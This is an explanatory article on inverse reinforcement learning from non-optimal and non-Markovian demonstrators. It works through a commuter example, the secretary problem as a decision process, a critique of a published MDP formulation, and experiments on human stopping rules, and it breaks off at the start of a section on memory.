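# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrators who are not optimal or not Markovian

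## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing a good reward by hand is hard even for tasks that people find easy, such as driving. IRL avoids this step by modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018). Researchers have also used IRL to study animals, and it is related to the older economic theory of revealed preference, which is used to infer what people want from what they choose.

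The demonstrator is the agent being observed, which may be a person, an animal or a program. Inferring its goals from its behaviour requires an assumption about how goals produce behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator chooses nearly as well as possible and considers only its present situation. People often do neither. For example, someone who must accept or reject job applicants one at a time (the secretary problem) may accept the next good one after a long run of disappointing ones. This rule is usually not optimal, and it depends on earlier applicants as well as the current one.

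### A commuter as a decision process

The standard model of the demonstrator's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma \leq 1$ that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Suppose a commuter can travel from her home station to her office by two routes. The direct line takes 20 minutes to the town centre. From there she walks 14 minutes, whether she leaves by the north or the south exit. The other route takes 15 minutes to an interchange, where a fast train (15 more minutes) and a slow train (45 more) leave from opposite sides of one platform. The states are the home station, the centre, the interchange and the office. The reward is minus the minutes spent, with $\gamma = 1$ because the trip is short. The total reward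 is −34 for the direct line, and −30 with the fast train or −60 with the slow train for the other route. The transitions are deterministic, but they would be random if a train sometimes broke down.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total of future reward from state $s$ onwards, and its Q-function is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$:

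$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,s')]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the commuter boards the slow train one day in five. Her value at the interchange is −(0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 45) = −21, so changing trains has a Q-value of −36 at the home station, and the direct line, at −34, is better for her. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, assumes the best choice at every later step. It gives −30 for changing trains, which makes that the better route.

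### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of extracting an MDP's reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, given the rest of the MDP. They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems optimise. They treated both the case where the learner is given the whole policy and the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

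The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, gives the condition they proved for finite state spaces. Call the demonstrator's action in each state $a_1$, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ be the list of rewards for the states. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0 .$$

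The factor $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ equals $V^\pi$. Multiplying it by $P_{a_1}-P_a$ compares the expected value of the next state under the demonstrator's action with that under the alternative, and the inequality requires that the alternative's is never higher. Since the condition is linear in $R$, linear programming can search for solutions.

Too many reward functions make the demonstrated policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added heuristics for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by the widest margin. These heuristics are sensible, but they encode a preference among rewards and add no evidence about the demonstrator.

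### Three models of how reward becomes behaviour

Later work dropped the assumption that the demonstrator behaves perfectly. An IRL method still needs a behaviour model, which specifies the policy a given reward produces, and it inverts this model to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat three such models as standard.

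The **optimality** model is Ng and Russell's. The demonstrator gives positive probability only to actions that maximise $Q^*$:

$$\pi(a\mid s)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s,a').$$

A commuter who always minimises travel time would never take the slow train. If a commuter takes it even one morning, a learner that assumes she acts optimally must discard that observation or conclude that she does not mind slow trains.

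The **Boltzmann** model makes better actions more probable without making worse ones impossible:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta Q^{*}(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta Q^{*}(s,a')\right)} .$$

At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches optimality. With $\beta = 0.1$ per minute, the commuter changes trains on about 60% of mornings and, once at the interchange, boards the slow train about 5% of the time. The formula contains $Q^*$, so she is assumed to compare the routes as if she would make no later mistakes, even though she sometimes does under the same model.

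The **maximum causal entropy** model, which Brian Ziebart introduced, puts the randomness into the objective. The demonstrator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the choice (zero when one action is certain, highest when all are equally likely) and $\alpha$ sets how much randomising is worth. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form with $1/\alpha$ for $\beta$, but with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$:

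$$Q^{S}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\left(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\right)\right].$$

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the maximum causal entropy model has the practical advantage of giving any set of demonstrations some probability. The model treats departures from the best action as random mistakes.

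The commuter example shows how this model differs from the Boltzmann model. With $\alpha = 10$, which matches $\beta = 0.1$, the entropy bonus is worth about 6.9 minutes at the town centre, where the two exits are equally good and she can randomise freely. At the interchange, one train is so much worse that having the choice adds only half a minute. The soft Q-values at the home station are −27.1 for the direct line and −29.5 for changing, so she takes the slower direct line on 56% of mornings, against 40% under Boltzmann. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that causal entropy policies may take suboptimal actions with high probability, whereas under Boltzmann the best action is always the most likely one.

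Skalse and Abate defend the causal entropy model as a description of bounded rationality, using a similar pair of trains. They argue that a traveller who sometimes makes mistakes may prefer a direct connection to a slightly faster route with changes. The arithmetic supports this only in part, because the objective rewards randomising and has no separate penalty for mistakes. If the town centre had only one exit, the direct line would lose its bonus and the commuter would again mostly change trains.

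### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Replacing optimality with a noisy model rules out the zero reward for anyone whose choices are not uniformly random, but a good deal of ambiguity survives. Suppose a learner credits the commuter with 10 extra points on reaching the interchange and charges her 10 on leaving it. Every complete trip scores what it did before, and no observation of her could tell the two rewards apart. The general version is potential shaping. Attach any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replace the reward by

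$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel in sequence along a trajectory, which subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from the $Q^*$ value of every action available in state $s$. The best action therefore stays best, and the Boltzmann probabilities do not change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping always preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant, no other kind of change is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the MDP.

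For the two noisy models, Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, with the noise parameter fixed, the policy determines the reward exactly up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between possible next states that leave the expected reward unchanged. If the learner does not know $\beta$, it cannot determine the reward's scale either, since doubling the reward and halving $\beta$ gives the same policy.

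Optimal behaviour reveals much less. A commuter who never boards the slow train might dislike it slightly or intensely. If she boards it by mistake about one time in twenty-one, the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 0.1$ implies a penalty of 30 minutes relative to the fast train. But that estimate depends entirely on the assumption that worse mistakes are rarer. If she boards the slow train because she is reading and not looking, the frequency of her mistakes doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

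Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, in models with an entropy bonus, observing behavior driven by the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, reduces ambiguity about the reward.

### Non-optimal and non-Markovian demonstrators

All three models make the policy a function of the present state. A demonstrator can be far from optimal and still satisfy this assumption. The commuter who takes the slow train one day in five satisfies it, as does one who takes the direct line every morning out of habit. Their choices may not follow the Boltzmann formula, but a learner with a better formula could in principle model them, because the state contains everything their choices depend on.

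Now suppose she takes the direct line on the morning after a slow-train day and changes trains on all other mornings. Even with the same trains running from the same station, her choice depends on what happened the day before, which the state "home station" does not record. Her rule is history-dependent, so she is non-Markovian. If she boards the slow train on one in five of the days when she changes, she will take the direct line on one morning in six. A learner given only the station can model her choice as random with that frequency, but cannot represent her rule.

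A demonstrator can be non-optimal, non-Markovian, or both. For example, a commuter who loses no time by alternating between the north and south exits is optimal, but her choice depends on which exit she took yesterday.

IRL leaves memory out because an MDP always has an optimal policy that uses only the present state, so remembering more can never raise the total reward. This result requires that the state record everything relevant and that the environment not react to the policy itself. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) contains a counterexample in which the second condition fails. A principal pays an agent to act on her behalf, and in some problems she earns strictly more with a history-dependent policy than with any Markov policy, because she can threaten to respond differently depending on how the agent reached a state. A demonstrator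 may therefore have good reasons to use a non-Markovian policy.

### The same person under two descriptions

If the commuter's state also records whether she took the slow train yesterday, the home station becomes two states. She takes the direct line in one and changes trains in the other, which is a Markov policy. Her behavior has not changed, so "non-Markovian" describes a rule together with a state description, not a trait of the person.

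Engineers use this when sensors leave something out. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, in a version where the controller receives only velocities. The velocities at one moment are not enough to act on, but adding them up over time reconstructs a state that is sufficient for predicting what comes next. A policy that acts on that state needs no further memory.

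If the learner defines the state as the entire past, every demonstrator is Markovian by construction. But a full history never recurs within one person's record, so the learner never sees the demonstrator in the same state twice. With two possible outcomes a day, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten days. It is more useful to ask whether a small addition to the state captures what the demonstrator remembers.

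History can also enter through the reward. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer rewards that depend on more than the current state, and *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) notes that people naturally describe many tasks that way ("if the robot enters a blue tile, then..."). The commuter could avoid the interchange after a bad day because a second bad day in a row would actually be worse for her, perhaps bringing a warning from her employer. Or she could care only about travel time and overestimate the risk of another bad day while the memory is fresh. History belongs in her reward in the first case and only in her decision rule in the second, but her choices could look identical in both.

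### What the recovered reward is for

How much this matters depends on what the learner will use the reward for. In the longer of their two articles, Skalse and Abate define an application as tolerating ambiguity when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in that application.

Learning the demonstrator's real objective is the most demanding use of inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who wants to act on the commuter's behalf needs to know what she cares about, so a reward that reproduces her choices but misrepresents her goals is a failure. Theorems on wrong behaviour models show that small errors in the model can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

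Predicting or imitating her is easier. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Gleave and Toyer explain why. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as minutes on trains and minutes on foot. An imitator whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

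This tolerance holds while the environment stays the same. Suppose a commuter never boards the slow train, and the learner infers a penalty of 16 for it, which fits her behaviour perfectly. If the railway then withdraws the fast train, the learner predicts that she will still change trains, at a cost of 15 + 16 = 31 against 34 for the direct line. In fact the slow train costs her 45, so she takes the direct line.

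A fitted reward can also help tell demonstrators apart, for instance to sort commuters into types. For this purpose, the reward has to be similar for people who behave alike and different for people who don't, but it need not be anyone's objective. An error that distorts every fit in the same way does no harm. However, the method can't separate people who follow different rules that produce the same fit. The commuter who alternates exits and one who tosses a coin at the town centre both leave by the north exit half the time, so a learner whose state omits yesterday's exit will assign them the same reward.

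## Writing the secretary problem as a decision process

Someone hiring under the rules of the secretary problem must decide on each applicant as they come, without knowing how good the remaining ones are, whereas the commuter knows how all her routes compare before she leaves home. The problem still reduces to an MDP with one state per applicant and an end state. With five applicants, all its probabilities and values fit in a short table.

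### The rules and their origin

*Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) gives the standard rules. There is one post, and the searcher knows the number of applicants, $N$. She interviews them one at a time, with every order equally likely. She can rank those she has seen from best to worst without ties, and she bases her decisions on these ranks alone. After each interview she accepts or rejects the applicant, and she cannot call back anyone she has rejected. She wins if she hires the best of all $N$ applicants, and hiring anyone else is worth nothing.

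Mathematicians passed the problem around by word of mouth in the 1950s. It first appeared in print in February 1960, when Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column as the game of googol. Someone writes different positive numbers on slips of paper and shuffles them face down, and the player turns them over one at a time, trying to stop at the largest. Lindley (1961) published the first solution in a scientific journal, using dynamic programming. In 1966 John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller extended the problem in several ways, such as letting the player choose more than once.

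Gardner's player sees the actual numbers, which might help her. Ferguson pointed out that the early solutions had overlooked this, and proved that an opponent can choose the numbers so that seeing them improves her chances by only an arbitrarily small amount. The rest of this section uses the version where the player sees only ranks.

### From applicants to candidates

After $k$ interviews, the searcher has a record of $k$ relative ranks, each giving an applicant's place among those seen up to then. Sonin (1999), in *The Elimination algorithm for the problem of optimal stopping*, starts from this full record and shows that the searcher can ignore nearly all of it. When applicants arrive in random order, the relative ranks are independent, so applicant $t$ is the best so far with probability $1/t$ whatever the earlier ranks were. An applicant who is not the best so far cannot be the best overall,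 so hiring one never wins.

The only decisions that matter are about candidates, the applicants who beat everyone before them. The state is the position $i$ of the current candidate. For example, state 3 means that the third applicant is the best of the first three.

Suppose the searcher rejects the candidate at position $i$. The next candidate appears at position $j$ if the applicants in between all fail to beat the one she rejected, and applicant $j$ succeeds. Applicant $t$ fails with probability $(t-1)/t$, so

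$$p(j\mid i)=\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+1}{i+2}\cdots\frac{j-2}{j-1}\cdot\frac{1}{j}=\frac{i}{j(j-1)},\qquad j>i .$$

Freeman (1983), in *The Secretary Problem and Its Extensions*, derives the same result more briefly. Among the first $j$ applicants, applicant $j$ is the best and applicant $i$ the second-best with probability $1/(j(j-1))$. Dividing by $1/i$, the probability that $i$ was a candidate, gives the formula $i/(j(j-1))$.

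If none of the remaining applicants beats the candidate at position $i$, no further candidate comes. The same cancelling product, carried on to $N$, gives this a probability of $i/N$. The candidate at position $i$ is the best of all exactly when this happens, so the value of accepting is also $i/N$, and rejecting loses in this case.

With five applicants, rejecting a candidate leads to these outcomes:

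| Rejected at | Next at 2 | Next at 3 | Next at 4 | Next at 5 | No further candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 2 | – | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 2/5 |
| 3 | – | – | 1/4 | 3/20 | 3/5 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 5 | – | – | – | – | 1 |

This state description assumes that the searcher never wants to hire a non-candidate. Freeman reviews a variant in which hiring either of the two best applicants counts as a win. The best policy there accepts only candidates for a while, and later also accepts an applicant who is second-best so far. The process above has no state in which the searcher could hire such an applicant, so a learner who uses it rules out the searcher's real objective before looking at any data.

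### Solving the problem with five applicants

Suppose that a searcher who rejects everyone gets nothing. Backward induction, Lindley's method, works from the last position to the first. A candidate at position 5 is certainly the best, so accepting is worth 1 and rejecting 0. At position 4, accepting a candidate is worth 0.8 and rejecting is worth 0.2, the probability that the fifth applicant is a candidate. At position 3, the searcher would accept any later candidate, so rejecting is worth 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/20 × 1 = 0.35, while accepting is worth 0.6.

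The comparison reverses at position 2, where rejecting is worth 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/10 × 1 = 0.433 and accepting only 0.4. Rejecting at position 1 is also worth 0.433, because the searcher would turn down a candidate at position 2 anyway, so in both cases she effectively starts choosing at the third applicant.

| Position $i$ | Accepting | Continuing | Better choice | Chance of winning if she accepts the first candidate from $i$ on |
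|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.433 | continue | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.433 | continue | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | accept | 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | accept | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | accept | 0.2 |

The stopping region, the set of states in which she should stop, is positions 3 to 5. The optimal policy is a cutoff rule that rejects the first two applicants and then accepts the next candidate. Under this policy she wins with probability 0.433, hires the wrong person with probability 0.167, and hires nobody with probability 0.4, the probability that the best applicant is among the first two.

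The last column covers every cutoff, including the bad ones that people may use. Ferguson gives the general formula. If the searcher accepts the first candidate from position $r$ on, her chance of winning is $1/N$ for $r=1$ and otherwise

$$\frac{r-1}{N}\sum_{j=r}^{N}\frac{1}{j-1}.$$

Applicant $j$ is the best of all with probability $1/N$. The searcher reaches $j$ only if the best of the $j-1$ earlier applicants is among the $r-1$ she rejected automatically, which happens with probability $(r-1)/(j-1)$.

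Starting to accept candidates at position 2 lowers the probability of winning by only 0.017 compared with the optimum. Because slight impatience makes so little difference, noisy behaviour models predict a lot of it. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$, a searcher who wants only to win accepts the first applicant 9% of the time, a candidate at position 2 about 42%, and a candidate at position 3 about 92%.

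### The limit for many applicants

Let $x$ be the fraction of applicants the searcher rejects automatically. As $N$ grows, Ferguson's sum approaches $-x\log x$, which is largest at $x=1/e$, where its value is also $1/e$, or about 0.368. The best rule is to reject roughly the first 37% of applicants and take the next candidate. It finds the best applicant about 37% of the time, however large $N$ is.

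Ferguson's example of a searcher is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who lost his wife in 1611 and interviewed eleven women as possible second wives before marrying the fifth. His friends had persuaded him to go back and propose to the fourth, but she turned him down. With eleven applicants, the optimal rule starts accepting at position five, so a learner who knew only whom Kepler married could mistake him for an optimal searcher.

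### The process that Qiao and Beling printed

Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to simulated searchers to sort them by their inferred rewards. In their MDP, the states are the candidate positions and the actions are accept and reject. It uses the transition probability derived above and a discount factor that they call "a selected constant". The MDP needs a few changes before it can be reused.

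The transition formula is printed with the condition $j \ge i$, both here and in their preprint, *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013), but the condition should be $j > i$. At $j=i$ the formula gives $1/(i-1)$, so a candidate rejected at position 2 would reappear with probability 1, in addition to the 0.6 probability that a later candidate appears. At position 1 the formula divides by zero. This is probably a misprint, since their version of the problem doesn't allow recalling a rejected applicant.

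With the condition corrected, the probabilities after a rejection add up to $1-i/N$ instead of 1, because the process has no end state to receive the rest. The omission doesn't change the values if ending without a further candidate is worth zero. But a program that rescales each row to add up to 1 would solve a different problem, in which another candidate always comes. A searcher facing five applicants could then reject everyone until position 5 and win every time.

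The treatment of "accept" is a more serious problem. Accepting leaves the process in the same state with probability 1, and the value function sums the discounted reward $R(s)$ over all steps. A searcher who accepts at position $i$ and keeps accepting therefore collects $R(i)$ at every step, for a discounted total of $R(i)/(1-\gamma)$.

### A reward that depends only on the state

Qiao and Beling describe two algorithms, one that assumes the reward depends only on the state and another that allows it to depend on the action too. Under the first, the searcher receives $R(i)$ for meeting a candidate at position $i$, whether or not she hires them. Since both actions bring the same immediate reward, only the repeated rewards after "accept" can make accepting attractive.

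So $R(i)$ differs from the value of hiring the candidate at position $i$. For accepting to be worth $i/N$ in total, the reward has to be $(1-\gamma)i/N$. With $\gamma=0.95$, a hire at position 3 worth 0.6 has a reward of 0.03. With these rewards, the optimal policy of the printed process is still correct, so for an optimal demonstrator only the scale is wrong.

For a demonstrator who makes mistakes, the printed process distorts more than the scale. Accepting is not final in it, because the searcher stays in state $i$ and can reject at the next step. Accepting too early therefore only delays her briefly. With $\gamma=0.95$ and the rewards just given, the gap in value between rejecting and accepting the first applicant shrinks from 0.233 to 0.011. The Boltzmann model with $\beta=10$ then predicts that she accepts the first applicant 47% of the time, instead of the correct 9%. At position 3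 the prediction changes only from 92% to 91%.

A learner that keeps $\beta$ and the other rewards fixed must lower $R(1)$ from 0.01 to about −0.22 to explain why she accepts the first applicant only 9% of the time. Keeping the first applicant for good would then be worth about −4.5, on a scale where hiring the best is worth 1. The learner would conclude that she strongly dislikes hiring the first applicant, although she only wants to hire the best one.

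Making "accept" lead to an end state and giving a reward of $i/N$ once, for that action, fixes this. If the algorithm requires rewards that depend only on the state, the process needs an additional "hired" state for each position, with the reward attached to that state.

### Discounting

Sonin notes that a discount factor is equivalent to a fixed chance, at each step, that the process ends with nothing. Its effect on the searcher's behaviour depends on what counts as a step. Freeman reviews an analysis by Rasmussen and Pliska in which the discount applies to every applicant interviewed, and the optimal searcher stops earlier than she would without it. With five applicants and a factor of 0.95 per interview, waiting at position 2 is worth 0.396, just below the 0.4 from accepting, so she should accept.

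In the candidate process, each step runs from one candidate to the next, however many interviews lie between them. Even if accepting gives a single reward and ends the search, waiting at position 2 is worth 0.412 with a discount factor of 0.95 per step. She should still reject there, and this holds until the factor falls below about 0.923. A learner that carries over a discount factor from one version of the process to the other will therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

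A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor will compensate by distorting the reward it infers. Suppose the demonstrator is perfectly patient and rejects at position 2, but the learner assumes a discount per interview. With a factor of 0.95, the learner can explain the rejection by valuing a hire at position 2 at slightly under 0.396, which is hardly a distortion. With a factor of 0.8, the value has to fall below 0.30, and the demonstrator seems to dislike early hires. If instead an impatient demonstrator accepts at position 2 and the learner assumes no discounting, the demonstrator seems to have a special liking for the second applicant.

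### Forced hiring of the last applicant

Gardner's game, Freeman's statement of the problem, and Qiao and Beling's all require a searcher who reaches the last applicant to hire them. This rule doesn't change the table for five applicants, because the searcher would hire a last applicant who is a candidate anyway, and hiring one who isn't is worth the same as hiring nobody.

Real demonstrators may care which of these happens. Suppose the searcher assigns a penalty $c$ to ending with a last applicant who is not a candidate, on the scale where hiring the best is worth 1. Rejecting a candidate at position 2 ends that way with probability 0.4, so it is worth $0.433-0.4c$, and she should accept once $c$ exceeds 1/12. The candidate process has no state for that outcome, so the learner cannot assign the penalty to it. To explain why she accepts, the learner has to raise the value of hiring at position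 2 from 0.4 to at least 0.433, which makes her dislike of a bad hire look like a preference for the second applicant.

Forced hiring also adds data that are uninformative about her preferences, because she has to accept any candidate who appears at position 5. Under the Boltzmann model, no finite reward makes accepting certain, so each recorded acceptance there favours a higher reward for position 5. This makes waiting look better at positions 3 and 4, where she chooses to accept, so the estimates for those positions have to rise too. A learner can avoid this by leaving forced acceptances out of the likelihood.

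## The stopping rules people use, and which of them the model can express

In the candidate process, a learner sees only the positions at which the searcher rejected or accepted a candidate. These positions are enough to describe the optimal searcher, who with five applicants rejects the first two and takes the next candidate. Whether they are enough to describe real people depends on the rules people follow, which psychologists and economists have studied in the laboratory since the 1960s.

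### Three rules of thumb

Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, tested people on the standard problem. Subjects saw only each applicant's rank among those interviewed so far. The experimenters compared each subject's decisions with three rules:

- The **cutoff rule** rejects a fixed number of applicants and then accepts the next candidate.
- The **candidate-count rule** accepts the next candidate after a fixed number of candidates have appeared, for instance "accept the third candidate".
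- The **successive non-candidate rule** accepts the first candidate who follows at least $k$ non-candidates in a row. A searcher who uses it takes a run of disappointing applicants as a sign that the next good one is worth having.

The cutoff rule is a Markov policy in the candidate process because the choice depends only on the current candidate's position. The other two rules generally are not. Suppose the third applicant is a candidate. That applicant is the third candidate if the second applicant was also a candidate, and the second candidate otherwise. The state is position 3 in both cases, but a searcher who wants the third candidate accepts in the first case and rejects in the second. A searcher who waits for one non-candidate does the opposite.

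One exception is the rule of accepting the second candidate. The first applicant is always a candidate, so this rule is the same as rejecting applicant 1 and taking the next candidate, which is a cutoff rule. The two rules make the same choice in every possible search, so a learner can't tell them apart and doesn't need to.

*Analysis of heuristic solutions to the best choice problem* (2003) compares these three classes of rules with the optimal policy. The best applicant is always the last candidate to appear, so a searcher who accepts the third candidate wins exactly when there are three candidates in total. With five applicants, that happens in 35 of the 120 possible orders, a probability of 0.292. Accepting the second candidate wins with probability 0.417, the same as the cutoff after applicant 1. The successive non-candidate rule does best with $k=1$, where it wins with probability 0.358.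 The optimal cutoff wins with probability 0.433, so the rules that need memory do worse here, though not by much in the case of the successive non-candidate rule.

### People usually stop too early

Seale and Rapoport's subjects tended to stop searching too soon, and later experiments have mostly found the same. Hsiao and Kemp (2020), in *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem*, tested whether this depends on how people are paid. Their 178 students each played the same ten sequences of up to 20 offers. The students saw the value of each offer but did not know the distribution the offers came from. One group earned money only for picking the highest offer, a second earned an amount proportional to the offer they accepted, and a third received a flat fee.

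Students who were paid only for finding the best offer searched longest. They stopped on average at offer 9.4 when the experimenters described the task as selling a house, and at offer 10.1 when the experimenters gave no context. The classical cutoff rule would have stopped at offer 13.6 on average on these sequences. These students found the best offer in 2.7 rounds out of ten, compared with 2.0 for students on commission and 1.6 for students on a flat fee. The cutoff rule would have found it in four rounds.

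So the payment scheme explains some of the early stopping but leaves a gap of about four offers, which a small cost of searching could explain. Either way, the model can express early stopping, because a searcher whose cutoff is too low still follows a Markov policy, though not the optimal one.

Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy also found early stopping in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* (2006), where subjects saw only ranks and their payoff rose with the quality of the person they hired. Of the three rules they tested, the one that described their subjects best had several thresholds, like the optimal policy for that payoff. The candidate process leaves out some of the searcher's choices here, as it does in the variant where hiring either of the two best applicants counts as a win.

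### Thresholds for people who see the values

Many experiments show people the actual numbers. If the searcher knows the distribution, the optimal rule is to accept a candidate whose value exceeds a threshold that falls as fewer numbers remain. With five numbers, the thresholds for the first four are the 82nd, 78th, 69th and 50th percentiles, and she accepts any candidate in last place. She then wins with probability 0.639, compared with 0.433 using ranks alone.

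Michael Lee's *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Human Decision-Making on an Optimal Stopping Problem* (2006) presents evidence that people use thresholds. Participants had to pick the largest of several numbers that they knew came from a uniform distribution. In *Threshold Models of Human Decision Making on Optimal Stopping Problems* (2014), Guan, Lee and Silva gave 56 students 64 problems of five numbers each. Half the students saw mostly high numbers and half mostly low ones. They excluded four students who often chose numbers that could not be the largest, and fitted a separate set of thresholds to each of the others. For most students, the fitted model matched 70–90% of their decisions, compared with 20% for guessing. Most students set their thresholds below the optimal ones, which is another form of stopping too early.

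Later models use fewer parameters. In Baumann and colleagues' linear threshold model, described in *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making*, the threshold at position $i$ is $a+bi$. The searcher needs only a starting level and a rate of change, and does no backward induction. *A Hierarchical Cognitive Threshold Model of Human Decision Making* instead describes each person by how far their thresholds deviate from the optimal ones. Its data came from 101 people who solved problems of length five and ten. Thresholds differed a lot between people, but the differences were stable across the two lengths, which suggests that they reflect the person more than the problem.

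*Cognitive models of sequential choice in the optimal stopping task*, a conference abstract, disputes the assumption that people use thresholds at all.

If people do use thresholds, a learner can represent their rule as a Markov policy by including the current candidate's value and position in the state. But these experiments rarely test directly for memory. Guan and colleagues tested for one kind, using a model in which each student's thresholds could move up or down with the difference between the current value and the one before it. Bayes factors, which weigh how well two models predict the data while penalising needless flexibility, gave moderate to strong evidence that the preceding value made no difference. This counts against one simple form of memory, but the test looked only one step back, so it doesn't rule out a student who counts candidates.

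Other forms of memory matter only under some payment schemes. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* includes a regret model, in which people accept an offer only if it exceeds both the optimal threshold and every earlier offer they passed up. If only the best offer pays, the second condition adds nothing, because an offer lower than an earlier one can't win. But some experiments pay the value of the chosen offer, including *Frontal EEG Asymmetry and Attachment Style During Sequential Decision-Making*, which used lists of 10, 15 and 20 offers from a known range. Earlier offers then don't affect what the current one is worth, so a searcher who still refuses to accept less than the best of them is following a history-dependent rule.

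### Whether people improve with practice

The experiments disagree most about whether people learn. Seale and Rapoport found no learning in problems that used ranks. Lee found none when people knew the distribution, and Campbell and Lee (2006) found none even with feedback and financial rewards. Guan and colleagues saw little sign of improvement, at least after the first eight problems.

In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) turned the problem into an online game in which a dictator makes the player open boxes of money and try to stop at the largest amount. Each player had either 7 or 15 boxes, with amounts drawn from one of three distributions. Players knew nothing about the distribution at the start, but it stayed the same from game to game. The 6,537 unpaid players played 48,336 games.

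In their first game, players won less often than the best rule that uses only ranks, which wins about 41% of games with 7 boxes and 39% with 15. They matched it by roughly the second game. Over the first ten games their win rate rose by about 25 percentage points, to within 5 to 10 points of the best possible rate for someone who knows the distribution (62% with 7 boxes and 60% with 15). Win rates rose in much the same way among people who played at least seven games, so the improvement isn't simply due to better players continuing to play.

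The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look. Goldstein and colleagues point out that earlier experimenters had either described the distribution in advance, shown samples from it, or shown participants only ranks, which left little to learn about the distribution. Earlier studies were also small. Campbell and Lee had 12 to 14 participants per condition, and they compared blocks of 40 games, while most of the improvement online came within the first ten games.

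A searcher who sees only ranks can learn only where to stop, and wins and losses give little information about that. With five applicants, the optimal cutoff wins only 1.7 percentage points more often than the cutoff after applicant 1. A searcher would have to play about 7,000 separate games with each rule for that difference to be twice its standard error. A searcher is therefore unlikely to learn the better cutoff from the results of a hundred games. The online players probably improved so quickly because every box helped them learn what a large amount of money looked like.

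Goldstein and colleagues' players changed their stopping rules from game to game. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning because a learner usually pools all of one demonstrator's searches as if a single policy had produced them. A model with a separate threshold for each box described the players best from the second game on with 7 boxes, and from the third game on with 15. After four games, the optimal thresholds for 7 boxes lay within the model's range of uncertainty. Pooling the first game with the tenth would therefore average the behavior of a beginner and a fairly good player.

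Earlier games also influenced players' choices. Among players who continued past a box they should have accepted, those who won anyway were less likely to stop in the second game than those who lost. Players who had stopped too early were more willing to do so again if they had won. The effect had faded by the fifth game, but until then players' choices depended on the previous game's result, which no description of the current boxes includes.

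### What memory looks like to the learner

Suppose a searcher has five applicants, need not hire the last, and always accepts the third. She never chooses at random. A learner who records only positions calculates how often she accepts the candidate at position $i$ when she reaches it.

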